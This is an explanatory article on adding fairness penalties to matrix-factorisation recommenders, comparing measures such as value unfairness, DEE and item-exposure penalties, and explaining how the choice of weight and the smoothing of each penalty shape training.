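# Fairness penalties in matrix factorisation: weighting accuracy against fairness, and why the weight is hard to choose

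## How does matrix factorisation predict ratings, and how can it treat groups unfairly?

A recommender system is software that selects items a particular person is likely to want, such as films, songs, job advertisements or university courses, from a large catalogue. Many such systems predict the rating a user would give each item they have not yet tried, then list the items with the highest predicted ratings first. Matrix factorisation is a standard way of making these predictions. It did especially well in the Netflix Prize, a public contest that the film-rental company Netflix announced in 2006.

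Predictions of this kind can serve some groups of people worse than others. Researchers have tried to correct this inside the training objective, the quantity that the fitting procedure makes as small as it can. Ordinarily that quantity is an accuracy loss, which grows as predicted ratings move away from real ones. A fairness penalty is a second term that grows with some measure of unfairness, and a number λ between 0 and 1 splits the emphasis between the two:

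(1 − λ) × accuracy loss + λ × fairness penalty

*Equal Experience in Recommender Systems* (Cho, Choi and Suh, 2022) uses a weight λ to balance accuracy against fairness. Setting λ to 0 ignores fairness and setting it to 1 ignores accuracy, so anyone who wants both has to choose a value in between. The choice is hard for practical and mathematical reasons, many of which stem from how plain matrix factorisation works and where it fails.

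### Filling in the rating matrix

The rating matrix is a table of all the ratings, with one row per user and one column per item. Most of its cells are blank. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes Netflix data with more than 100 million ratings of more than 17,000 films by about 500,000 customers, which fill a little over 1 per cent of the cells. MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings common in fairness research, is about 4 per cent full. Most papers write Ω for the set of filled cells.

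Matrix completion is the task of working out a matrix's blank cells from its filled ones. This is impossible without some further assumption, since a blank cell could hold anything. The usual assumption is low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted mixture of the same few basic rows. For ratings, this rests on the common belief that a few factors account for most of a person's taste. In *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, Candès and Recht (2008) note that a matrix with n rows, n columns and rank r has only (2n − r)r free numbers, so 1,000 users, 1,000 items and rank 10 leave 19,900 unknowns instead of a million. They proved that on the order of n^1.2 × r × log n observed cells suffice, with very high probability, to recover the whole matrix exactly. The proof assumes that these cells are a uniformly random sample and that the matrix's information is not concentrated in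 a few rows or columns. Ratings violate the first assumption, because real users do not pick what to rate at random.

Matrix factorisation settles the number of factors, d, in advance. Each user i gets a vector pᵢ of d numbers and each item j gets a vector qⱼ of the same length. The predicted rating is

yᵢⱼ = pᵢ · qⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. The offset uᵢ captures how generous a rater the user is, and vⱼ how well people like the item in general. Koren and colleagues keep the overall average rating as a separate number and measure both offsets from it. In their example the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* sits 0.5 above that, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to rate 0.3 below it. The offsets alone give 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. Now add some invented vectors, (0.8, −0.5) for Joe and (−0.5, 0.6) for *Titanic*. Their product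 is −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7, so the full prediction is 3.2 stars.

Nobody writes these numbers in by hand. Training finds them by minimising an objective, which Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, set up as

(1/N) Σ (rᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)² + (μ/2) (Σ ‖pᵢ‖² + Σ ‖qⱼ‖²)

Here rᵢⱼ is a real rating, N is the number of observed ratings, and the first sum covers only those ratings. The second part is the L2 term, which keeps the vectors small. Without it, a vector of fifty numbers for a user with three ratings could match those three perfectly with extreme values that don't help predict any others, which is called overfitting. Many papers write the L2 weight μ as λ, which is easy to confuse with the fairness weight. Koren and colleagues, like Cho and colleagues, sum the squared errors instead of averaging them. This makes no difference when accuracy is the only term. But with a million ratings, the sum is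 a million times the average, so the same weight on any second term has a very different effect in the two versions.

The commonest way to minimise such an objective is gradient descent, which changes every number a little in the direction that lowers the total. In the version Koren and colleagues describe, the procedure takes one rating at a time, computes the error e (real minus predicted), and updates

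p ← p + γ(e q − μ p)  and  q ← q + γ(e p − μ q)

where γ is a small step size. Suppose Joe really gave *Titanic* 4 stars, so that e = 0.8. With γ and μ both at 0.1 and the offsets left alone, Joe's vector becomes (0.752, −0.447), the film's becomes (−0.431, 0.554), and the prediction rises from 3.20 to about 3.33. The film's vector has moved as well, and it enters the prediction for every other user. This is how one person's rating changes another person's recommendations. It is also why the people who supply most of the ratings have the most influence on the result.

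Researchers hide some of the ratings when fitting a model, because a good fit to known ratings doesn't show how well the model predicts new ones. As Rampisela (2026) explains in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, they fit the model on a training set, use a validation set to choose settings such as μ and d, and keep a test set for the final score. The usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error on the hidden ratings. In the Netflix Prize, the company's own system scored 0.9514, a typical miss of about one star, and the grand prize required 0.8563. RMSE averages over ratings, not over people or groups, so a group that contributes few ratings barely affects it.

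### Honest ratings, unfair predictions

If 90 men rate a course 2 and 10 women rate it 4, a model that must predict the same rating for everyone minimises squared error by predicting 2.2. This is off by 0.2 for the men and 1.8 for the women, even though every rating is sincere. User and item vectors can correct this by letting the model predict different ratings for different people, but only if the ratings contain enough evidence of who differs from whom.

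The observed ratings sometimes contain too little information to recover the missing ones. Candès and Recht give the extreme example of a matrix that is zero everywhere except in one cell. Someone who sees a random 90 per cent of its cells will see only zeros one time in ten, and will have no reason to suspect that the missing cells are different. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove something similar for recommendation. Their model has a majority who like only mainstream items and a minority who like only niche ones, with zero standing for no interest. If the sample misses every positive rating that minority users would give to niche items, then the sparsest of the lowest-rank matrices that fit the data has zeros in all the niche columns, so it predicts that minority users have no interest in the items they like. In small examples, missing two cells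 out of a hundred is enough. The theorem concerns exact rank minimisation, which is more idealised than the factorisation used in practice, so it shows how the failure can happen but not how often it does.

Yao and Huang tested the ordinary method on a simulated course recommender. They chose this case because women are underrepresented in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In 2010 women earned 18 per cent of bachelor's degrees in computer science. The simulation has 400 students of four types, women and men who do or do not enjoy STEM. It has 300 courses of three types: those that appeal to most women (F in the table), STEM courses, and those that appeal to most men (M). A rating is +1 if the student likes the course and −1 if not. One table gives the probability that a student likes a course, and another gives the probability that the student rates it.

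| Student type | Share of students, skewed | Likes F | Likes STEM | Likes M | Rates F | Rates STEM | Rates M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not STEM | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Women, STEM | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Men, STEM | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Men, not STEM | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Yao and Huang compared four conditions. In the uniform one, each type makes up a quarter of the students, and every student has a 0.4 chance of rating each course. The second condition replaces the flat 0.4 with the rating probabilities in the table. Yao and Huang call this observation bias, meaning that some types of user rate some types of item less often, so the data under-record their preferences. The third replaces the equal shares with the skewed ones. They call this population imbalance, meaning that some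 types of user are rarer than others. The fourth makes both changes. In every condition, a student who rates a course reports a true preference.

They fitted matrix factorisation with no fairness term and compared its predictions for the unrated cells with the true expected ratings, averaging the results over five random runs. A 0.8 chance of liking, for example, gives an expected rating of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This comparison is possible only in a simulation, because nobody knows how real users would have rated the items they left blank.

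Prediction error was lowest with uniform data, higher with biased observation, higher still with a skewed population, and highest with the two together. Four measures of unfairness, each of which compares how far predictions miss for women and for men, rose in the same order. These problems came from which ratings the model received, not from its capacity. The expected ratings in the table form a matrix of rank 2 (the first type's row is the exact negative of the third's, and the second's of the fourth's), so the two-number vectors that Yao and Huang used could have reproduced them perfectly.

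Some of the harm in the observation-bias condition may come from having fewer ratings rather than from the bias itself. If the three course types are equally common, each cell in that condition has an average chance of 0.3 of being observed, compared with 0.4 for every cell in the skewed-population condition, so there are about a quarter fewer ratings. Population skew's ranking above observation bias also depends on how strong a skew Yao and Huang chose for each, and a milder population skew might well have reversed the order.

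The exception was non-parity, the difference between the average predicted ratings for women and for men. It rose sharply under biased observation but barely changed with the skewed population. Yao and Huang comment that biased observation makes the ratings themselves differ on average between the groups, so a high non-parity score need not mean that anyone is being treated unfairly. They do not explain why the skewed population had so little effect, which is odd because, with equal numbers of each course type, the skewed shares imply that men like 56 per cent of courses on average and women 44 per cent.

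### Two meanings of "population imbalance"

Women and men are still half the students each, but the skewed shares also lower the proportion of women who like a given STEM course from 50 to 32 per cent, while for men it rises to 68. Cho and colleagues call this kind of gap between what two groups truly like "population imbalance", even though they credit the term to Yao and Huang. The causes and remedies can differ, so it is safer to keep "population imbalance" for rare types of user and to call a real difference in average liking a preference gap. In Yao and Huang's simulation, the population imbalance creates the preference gap.

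Cho and colleagues varied one source of unfairness at a time, with 600 students and 400 courses. They measured the equal-experience gap (DEE), which is how far the share of positive predictions in each pairing of user group and item group departs from the overall share. First they made all ratings equally likely to be observed and widened the preference gap. Students liked their own group's courses with probability 0.4 and the other group's with probability 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1. Under ordinary training, DEE rose from 0.20 to 0.59. Next they set every liking probability to 0.4 and lowered the chance of observing a rating of the other group's courses from 0.03 to 0.01, while keeping it at 0.2 for the student's own group. DEE rose from 0.08 to 0.12.

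On ratings of +1 and −1, RMSE stayed below 0.09 in the first experiment and ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 in the second. A high DEE can therefore occur when the model is almost perfect and the students really do differ, or when the model is poor and they don't. People disagree about whether the first case is unfair, but a fairness penalty based on DEE treats it as unfair.

Real data mix the sources. In the MovieLens figures that Yao and Huang report, women and men both give action films an average of 3.45 stars, but men rate about 83 of them each and women 52, which looks like observation bias. Musicals average 3.79 stars from women and 3.58 from men, which looks like a preference gap. But these averages cover only the films people chose to watch and rate, so we can't tell from the ratings alone how much of either pattern reflects taste.

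### Users and items

Everything so far concerns groups of users. *Fairness in Recommendation*, a survey by Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), distinguishes user fairness, which is usually about the quality of the recommendations that different people receive, from item fairness, which is usually about exposure, or how prominently a system displays an item. The items may be people, as when a system ranks job applicants for a recruiter. A common formula for exposure gives position i in a list a weight of 1/log(1 + i), so first place gets about three and a half times the weight of tenth, even if their predicted ratings are nearly equal.

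Low-rank methods can fail items for much the same reason that they fail users. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) examines principal component analysis, a relative of matrix factorisation that summarises a table by the few directions along which it varies most. The leading directions carry little information about less popular items, and they tend to represent single popular items rather than what items have in common.

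Yao and Huang's measures compare only groups of users, and they left item groups to future work. DEE covers every pairing of a user group with an item group. A recommender can be equally accurate for women and men and still recommend them different kinds of course, which Rampisela notes may perpetuate social stereotypes. DEE detects this difference, but measures that compare errors between user groups do not.

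## Which measures of unfairness can be added to the objective?

A fairness penalty can be any quantity that is computable from the predicted ratings and grows as the model treats groups or items less fairly. Most penalties compare either the predictions that two groups receive or the errors in those predictions. The choice between them depends largely on how much one trusts the recorded ratings.

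### Making predictions independent of a group

The approach began with classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as good and bad credit risks. Kamishima, Akaho and Sakuma (2011), in *Fairness-aware Learning through Regularization Approach*, proposed adding a fairness term to the training objective. Deleting the sensitive feature, such as gender or race, is simpler but often not enough. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, illustrate this with census records that Calders and Verwer had analysed earlier. About 30 per cent of the men in the records had high incomes but only 11 per cent of the women, a gap of 19 percentage points. A simple classifier trained on the records predicted high incomes with a gap of 34 points. Without the gender column the gap was still 28 points, because other columns were related to gender.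 Matrix factorisation has no gender column to delete, but it learns each user's vector from that user's ratings, which may reflect gender.

The 2012 penalty is the mutual information between the predicted class Y and the sensitive feature S, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other:

I(Y; S) = Σ P(y, s) log [ P(y, s) / (P(y) P(s)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of values. If Y and S are independent, P(y, s) equals P(y) P(s), so every logarithm is 0 and so is the total. Any dependence makes the total positive.

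Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency Improvement of Neutrality-Enhanced Recommendation*, built penalties of this kind into matrix factorisation. Their concern was the "filter bubble", the worry that personalised systems narrow what people see without their noticing. In their design the user picks a viewpoint, such as a film's age or the user's own gender, and the system tries to predict ratings that do not depend on it. They argue that nobody can build a recommender that is neutral from every viewpoint, because recommending something means giving some features more importance than others. Their objective is

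sum of squared errors + c × fairness penalty + μ × L2 term

where c, the penalty coefficient, does the same job as the fairness weight λ but can be any positive number.

Training with a mutual information penalty on 100,000 ratings did not finish in several days, so Kamishima and colleagues tried two simpler penalties that took minutes. Mean matching squares the difference between the average predictions for the two viewpoint values. Rating matching predicts each user's rating of each item under both viewpoint values and adds up the squared differences. It is stricter because it applies to every user-item pair, not just on average. But if the viewpoint is gender, it requires predicting a woman's rating as if she were a man, and Kamishima and colleagues concede that such a number may not mean anything.

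Neither penalty was better in every case. On a small set of film ratings, the average predicted ratings of older and newer films differed by 0.36 stars, and mean matching closed this gap while rating matching did not. Women's and men's averages already differed by only 0.024 stars, so mean matching had almost nothing to correct, but rating matching still reduced the dependence on gender.

*Recommendation Independence* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2018) defined the general goal as statistical independence between the recommendation outcome and the sensitive feature. Equal average predictions do not guarantee independence. Suppose a model predicts 3 stars for every woman, 1 star for half the men and 5 stars for the other half. Both groups average 3, but a system that recommends anything above 4 will recommend things only to men. The 2018 penalties therefore match the variance of the predictions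 as well as their mean. *Learning Fair Canonical Polyadical Decompositions using a Kernel Independence Criterion* (2021) mentions another penalty from the same line of work that compares whole distributions using the Bhattacharyya distance, which is larger when two distributions overlap less.

Yao and Huang use a plain version of mean matching as their baseline and call it non-parity:

non-parity = | average predicted rating for women − average predicted rating for men |

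Like mean matching, it is 0 in the example above. It is also 0 if women get high predictions only for literature and men only for science, provided the averages are the same.

### Comparing errors

A model can predict every expected rating exactly and still have high non-parity. With the skewed population in Yao and Huang's course simulation, women like 44 per cent of courses and men like 56 per cent. Their average expected ratings are therefore −0.12 and +0.12, so such a model would have a non-parity of 0.24. Because of this, Yao and Huang proposed four measures that compare predictions with real ratings.

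For each item j, let eⱼ(W) be the average predicted rating minus the average real rating among the women who rated it, and let eⱼ(M) be the same for men. With n items, the measures are:

- value unfairness = (1/n) Σ | eⱼ(W) − eⱼ(M) |
- absolute unfairness = (1/n) Σ | |eⱼ(W)| − |eⱼ(M)| |
- underestimation unfairness = (1/n) Σ | max(0, −eⱼ(W)) − max(0, −eⱼ(M)) |
- overestimation unfairness = (1/n) Σ | max(0, eⱼ(W)) − max(0, eⱼ(M)) |

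Value unfairness is high when a model rates a course too high for one group and too low for the other, so that men hear about STEM courses they don't want while women who do want them hear nothing. Absolute unfairness ignores the direction of the errors and compares only their size. Underestimation unfairness suits cases where a missed recommendation costs more than an unnecessary one, as when a top student never hears of a subject she would excel in. Overestimation unfairness suits cases where each recommendation takes time to consider. Some invented errors on a single item show how the four differ:

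| Women's average error | Men's average error | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute unfairness is 0 in the top row because the errors for women and men are the same size, even though they go in opposite directions. Overestimation unfairness is 0 in the second row, where only women's predictions are too low, and underestimation unfairness is 0 in the third, where only women's predictions are too high. All four measures are 0 in the last row, although the model predicts badly for both groups.

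The formulas also imply that value unfairness is always the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness, and that absolute unfairness can never be larger than value unfairness, as the table illustrates. The published scores do not fit this sum exactly. For plain factorisation on film ratings, *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences* (Yao and Huang, 2017), a shorter workshop paper, reports a value unfairness of 0.234, while the other two add up to 0.260. The code used may have differed slightly from the printed formulas.

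The second relation conflicts with one of Yao and Huang's examples. They write that if women's predictions are off by 2 points in either direction and men's are within 1 point, absolute unfairness is high while value unfairness may be low. But the formula averages the errors before taking their size, so errors in opposite directions on the same item cancel. The example would be possible if the formula took the size of each error first and then averaged.

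This cancelling matters in the paper's own simulation. When each type of student is equally common, half the women have an expected rating of +0.6 for a STEM course and the other half −0.6. Suppose a model predicts 0 for every woman and is exactly right for every man. If all students are equally likely to rate the course, the average error is about 0 for both groups, so all four measures are also about 0, even though the model is useless to women choosing STEM courses.

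### Comparing shares of positive predictions

Cho and colleagues count recommendations instead of averaging ratings. They call a prediction positive if it reaches a threshold τ and compare the share of positive predictions in different parts of the rating matrix. The result depends on the choice of τ. With τ at 3 stars, predictions of 2.9 for women and 3.1 for men give the largest possible gap, while predictions of 3.1 for women and 5 for men give none.

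Two of their measures look at one side of the matrix at a time. Writing P(+) for the share of positive predictions, they are

CVS = | P(+ | item group 1) − P(+ | item group 0) |

UGF = | P(+ | user group 1) − P(+ | user group 0) |

CVS stands for Calders and Verwer's score, which was 0.19 in the census records. Here it compares kinds of items, such as science and literature courses, instead of men and women. UGF stands for user-oriented group fairness, which Cho and colleagues credit to *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021).

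That paper defines something else. It divides users by how active they are, and it compares the average quality of the recommendations that the two groups receive:

| average quality for group 1 − average quality for group 2 | ≤ ε

Its quality scores are F1, which combines the share of recommended items that the user wants with the share of wanted items that the system recommends, and NDCG, which gives more credit for wanted items nearer the top. A system satisfies the condition if the gap is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε. *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses the same definition, again grouping users by activity. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), which repeated a study of this kind, found that the definition of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups strongly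 affected how well the fairness method worked.

The two versions of UGF can give opposite results. If every user gets a list of ten items, every user has the same share of positive predictions, so Cho and colleagues' UGF is 0 even if one group's lists are excellent and the other's worthless. The original measure would be large. However, the original gap also closes when the better-served group's lists get worse, and the 2021 paper warns that a very small ε may make that group's lists much worse. When Cho and colleagues compare their method with a "UGF-based" one, that method uses a form of parity, not the 2021 measure.

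CVS can also hide a large difference. Cho and colleagues show this with a table of six users and six items, in which 1 marks a positive prediction. Among women there are nine 1s for literature and none for science, and the two subjects have equal totals overall, which determines the men's half of the table:

| | Literature 1 | Literature 2 | Literature 3 | Science 1 | Science 2 | Science 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
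| Woman 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Man 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Man 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Literature and science each have nine positive cells out of 18, so CVS is 0. Women and men also have nine positive cells out of 18 each, so UGF is 0. But no woman gets a science course and no man gets a literature course.

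### One condition that implies four

Cho and colleagues' first remedy is to look at item groups separately within each user group. They call a system that passes this test one with equalised recommendation, and measure departures from it by

DER = Σ | P(+ | user group) − P(+ | user group, item group) |

where the sum covers every pairing of a user group with an item group. For women in the table above, the overall share is 0.5, while the shares for literature and science are 1 and 0, so women contribute 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Men contribute the same, and DER is 2.

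But DER is 0 if women get positive predictions for 10 per cent of courses of each kind and men for 90 per cent. The equal-experience gap, DEE, avoids this by comparing every pairing with the share over the whole matrix:

DEE = Σ | P(+) − P(+ | user group, item group) |

The next table gives all four measures for some invented shares, with groups of equal size. Its first row is the six-by-six example.

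| Women, literature | Women, science | Men, literature | Men, science | CVS | UGF | DER | DEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cho and colleagues justify DEE with a property of mutual information. Let Y be the prediction (positive or not), G the user's group and H the item's group. They want Y to be independent of G, of H, of G within each item group, and of H within each user group. All four conditions hold if Y is independent of the pair (G, H).

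The proof starts from an identity about logarithms. For any values y, g and h,

log [ P(y | g, h) / P(y) ] = log [ P(y | h) / P(y) ] + log [ P(y | g, h) / P(y | h) ]

because P(y | h) cancels on the right. Averaging both sides over all the cells of the matrix gives the chain rule:

I(Y; G, H) = I(Y; H) + I(Y; G | H)

The last term is the dependence between the prediction and the user's group that remains once the item's group is known. Splitting the logarithm the other way gives

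I(Y; G, H) = I(Y; G) + I(Y; H | G)

Mutual information is never negative, so if the left side is 0, both terms on the right of each equation must also be 0, which gives the four conditions. One term being 0 does not make the left side 0. In the six-by-six table, I(Y; H) is 0 but I(Y; G | H) is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no prediction, so the joint dependence is also one bit.

DEE is 0 exactly when every pairing has the same share of positive predictions, which is the joint condition, though DEE is not itself a mutual information. Neither CVS nor UGF can be larger than DEE, so a small DEE means that both are small. In Cho and colleagues' results for Last FM, a set of music-listening records, one model has a CVS of 0.3221 but a DEE of 0.0644. This is likely a misprint, and the CVS was probably 0.0322. A joint measure is also practical because it needs one penalty and one weight, whereas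 separate penalties for users and items would need a weight each.

DER is closer to DEE than Cho and colleagues suggest. They compute the shares over every cell of the matrix, which pairs each user with each item exactly once, so a DER of 0 forces CVS to 0 and only the gap between user groups can remain. They point out that a DER of 0 might leave predictions dependent on the kind of item, but that doesn't apply to shares computed this way, even though independence within each user group does not in general imply independence overall.

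DEE does not measure whether predictions are right. It is 0 when a system recommends nothing to anyone, as in the last row of the table, and when women get their full share of science recommendations but the wrong women get them. It also counts real differences in taste as unfairness. Suppose women and men each like 40 per cent of their own group's courses and 10 per cent of the other group's. The overall share is then 25 per cent, and perfect predictions have a DEE of 4 × 0.15 = 0.6.

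### Should the recorded ratings count as true preferences?

Yao and Huang hold that parity is appropriate only when preferences have nothing to do with the sensitive feature. They argue that gender, race and age influence what people like, so forcing equal predictions may seriously damage the recommendations. Their measures borrow from equal opportunity, an idea from Hardt and colleagues' work on classifiers. Equal opportunity requires a classifier to be right equally often for each group among the people who truly belong in a given class. A model can then make different predictions for women and men, provided it is about as accurate for both.

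Cho and colleagues reply that equal accuracy can preserve the effects of past steering. In their example, every woman in the data has rated a science course close to zero. Reducing value unfairness may push the predicted ratings for women towards zero, so the system almost never recommends the course to them and they get no chance to try it. They add that selecting items by recorded preference strengthens the bias over time, because the less-preferred subject gets less and less exposure.

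The disagreement is partly about how the low ratings arose. In the workshop paper, Yao and Huang acknowledge that their measures assume people rate according to their true preferences, and that real data probably violate this assumption. For instance, a student's rating of a course may depend on whether the class was welcoming. Yao and Huang suggest that correcting for this may require information from outside the ratings. The penalty also can't compare women's and men's errors on a course that no woman has rated, because there is no average error for women on that course.

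DEE uses only predictions, so it does not need such ratings. But it doesn't distinguish preferences that come from steering from those that don't, and it pushes towards equal shares in both cases. It can also reach equal shares by recommending less science to men, without recommending any more to women. Cho and colleagues suggest a compromise that requires independence only among cells with the same true rating, so that all pairings of groups have equal chances of a positive prediction for items the user really likes. This again depends on trusting the ratings, because if women rated science low due to how others treated them, a system that doesn't recommend science to them passes the test.

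The better choice depends on what the system recommends and who asked for fairness. In Kamishima and colleagues' 2013 design, the user requests neutrality, so the objection that parity overrides people's tastes is weak. The case for parity is also strong for a system that recommends job applicants, an example Kamishima and colleagues give in 2018, because a gap between groups can keep people from getting work. The case is weaker for films. If women rate musicals a little higher than men do, equalising the recommendations would mostly give people films they like less.

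### Exposure of individual items

All these measures need group labels. Togashi and Abe (2022), in *Fair Matrix Factorisation for Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, penalise unequal treatment of individual items instead, so their penalty doesn't need any. Their data record only whether a user has interacted with an item (1) or not (0), and their model predicts a score for each pair. With m users, the penalty is

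½ Σⱼ ( (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ )²

One penalty takes each item's average predicted score over all users, squares it, and adds up the results. Because of the squaring, a few very high averages raise the penalty sharply, so adding it to the objective makes the model less likely to give the same popular items high scores for everyone.

The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, would be a more direct choice. It is half the average difference between two items' exposure, divided by the average exposure. Togashi and Abe avoided it because it is not differentiable and so is hard to optimise. Their substitute measures the size of the scores, not strictly their inequality. Three items with average scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.415, while three items that all average 0.6 give 0.54, although the second set is perfectly equal. The penalty is lowest, at 0, when every average is 0, and only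 the accuracy loss keeps the scores from shrinking towards 0.

Nearly equal scores also don't guarantee nearly equal exposure. If every user has a score of 0.51 for one item and 0.50 for another, a system that shows each user a single item gives the first item all the exposure. The penalty's averages also run over all users, so the best vector for one user depends on the other users' vectors. Without the penalty, Togashi and Abe's method could compute each user's vector separately while holding the item vectors fixed.

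## How is a factorisation trained once the penalty is added?

Gradient descent can train a factorisation with a fairness penalty much as it trains one without. Each step must also calculate how the model treats each group, and the penalty needs a usable slope, which absolute values and yes-or-no thresholds do not always have. Very large systems often rely on a faster method that stops working when the penalty links users together.

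### One training step

Koren and colleagues' procedure updates the vectors after every single rating. A group's average error depends on all of the group's ratings, so Yao and Huang and Cho and colleagues instead compute the gradient from all the training data at once. One step goes as follows:

1. Predict a rating yᵢⱼ for every cell that the objective uses.
2. Find the slope of the accuracy loss for each observed rating, which is (2/N)(yᵢⱼ − rᵢⱼ) when the loss is an average.
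3. Compute the group statistics, such as women's and men's average errors on each item, and from these the slope of the penalty for each prediction.
4. Combine the two slopes into gᵢⱼ = (1 − λ) × accuracy slope + λ × penalty slope.
5. Pass the result on to the vectors. The gradient for pᵢ is Σⱼ gᵢⱼ qⱼ + μ pᵢ, the gradient for qⱼ is Σᵢ gᵢⱼ pᵢ + μ qⱼ, and every number moves a little against its gradient.

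Suppose three men rate a course 2, one woman rates it 4, and the model predicts 2.5 for all of them. The accuracy slopes are 0.25 for each man and −0.75 for the woman. Her error is −1.5 and the men's average error is 0.5, so the gap that value unfairness measures is 2. Raising her prediction by 0.1 narrows the gap by 0.1, while lowering one man's prediction by 0.1 narrows it by 0.033. The penalty slopes are therefore −1 for her and 1/3 for each man. With λ at 0.5, the combined slopes are −0.875 and 0.29, so training raises her prediction and lowers the men's.

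The penalty acts three times as strongly on the woman as on any one man, because each rating makes up a larger part of a smaller group's average. The combined slopes add up to zero, so the course's own offset does not change. Raising everyone's prediction by the same amount would not change the gap, so the penalty can only work by making the model predict differently for women and men.

Yao and Huang take 250 training steps, and Cho and colleagues take 1,000. Both use Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Neither procedure is certain to find the best model, because the objective has many low points and training settles in one of them, which may not be the lowest.

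### Smoothing the absolute value

Most of the fairness measures contain an absolute value. The slope of |x| is −1 below zero and +1 above it, with no single slope at zero. The penalty therefore pushes a small gap as strongly as a large one, which matters most when training is going well and the gaps are small. If each step moves a gap by 0.1, a gap of 0.03 becomes −0.07, then 0.03 again, and so on.

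The usual remedy is the Huber loss, which replaces the point of the V with a curve:

H(x) = ½x² if |x| ≤ δ, and δ(|x| − ½δ) otherwise

Near zero the slope is x, so the penalty pushes less as the gap closes. Yao and Huang use a variant that squares the gap whenever it is less than 1. A gap of 0.1 then has a slope of 0.2, instead of the slope of 1 that the absolute gap would give. On their film data the average gap per film was about 0.23, so training probably minimised squared gaps for most films, although the published scores are absolute gaps. Squaring concentrates training on the films with the largest gaps and does little to reduce the small ones.

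Cho and colleagues set δ to 0.01, which caps the slope of their smoothed penalty at 0.01 and makes it about a hundred times weaker than DEE itself unless the gaps are already tiny. Their λ of 0.99 on simulated data corresponds to a penalty coefficient of 99, which multiplied by 0.01 is a coefficient of about 1 on the unsmoothed DEE. Their λ of 0.9 on real data comes to about 0.09. The same λ can therefore give fairness very different weights in two programs that smooth the penalty differently.

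### Smoothing a count

DEE, CVS and UGF all depend on the share of predictions that reach a threshold τ. If τ is 3, moving a prediction from 2.5 to 2.6 does not change this share, so the slope is zero. At exactly 3 the share jumps, and the slope is undefined. The slope therefore gives gradient descent no direction in which to move the predictions.

Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, introduced a way round this for classifiers, and Cho and colleagues adapted it to recommendation. Kernel density estimation replaces each prediction with a small bell curve centred on it, and counts the part of the curve that lies above the threshold. With m users and n items, the smoothed share is

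P(+) ≈ (1/mn) Σ F((τ − yᵢⱼ)/h)

where F(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the right of x. The bandwidth h sets the width of the curves. A prediction exactly at the threshold counts as a half, and one that is a full bandwidth above it counts as 0.84. Four invented predictions with a threshold of 3 show the effect of h:

| Prediction | Exact count | h = 0.5 | h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
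| 2.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2.9 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 3.1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 3.4 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Share | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The wide bandwidth gets the share slightly wrong but gives every prediction a slope. The narrow one gets the share right, but all four predictions are at least ten bandwidths from the threshold, where the curve is practically flat. The slope for a single prediction is f((τ − yᵢⱼ)/h) divided by mnh, where f is the height of the bell curve. At three bandwidths from the threshold, this slope is about 1 per cent of its peak.

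Cho and colleagues use h = 0.01. On a five-star scale with τ at 3, the penalty therefore acts almost entirely on predictions between 2.97 and 3.03. Training still works because MovieLens 1M has about 23.6 million cells, and some of their predictions are always in that range. But a model can also lower its DEE by moving many predictions from just under 3 stars to just over, which would hardly change users' ranked lists.

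Work on classifiers gives some idea of how much the bandwidth matters, although the kernels there compare whole distributions instead of smoothing a count. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), bandwidths of 1 or less on census data gave very small gaps between groups, but only because the classifier had become almost random. Results were stable between 2 and 20. *FairSplit* (2026) found that every bandwidth from 2 to 10 cut the gap in positive predictions by 53 to 65 per cent on a set of face images. These values depend on the scale of the data, so they can't be used to choose h for ratings.

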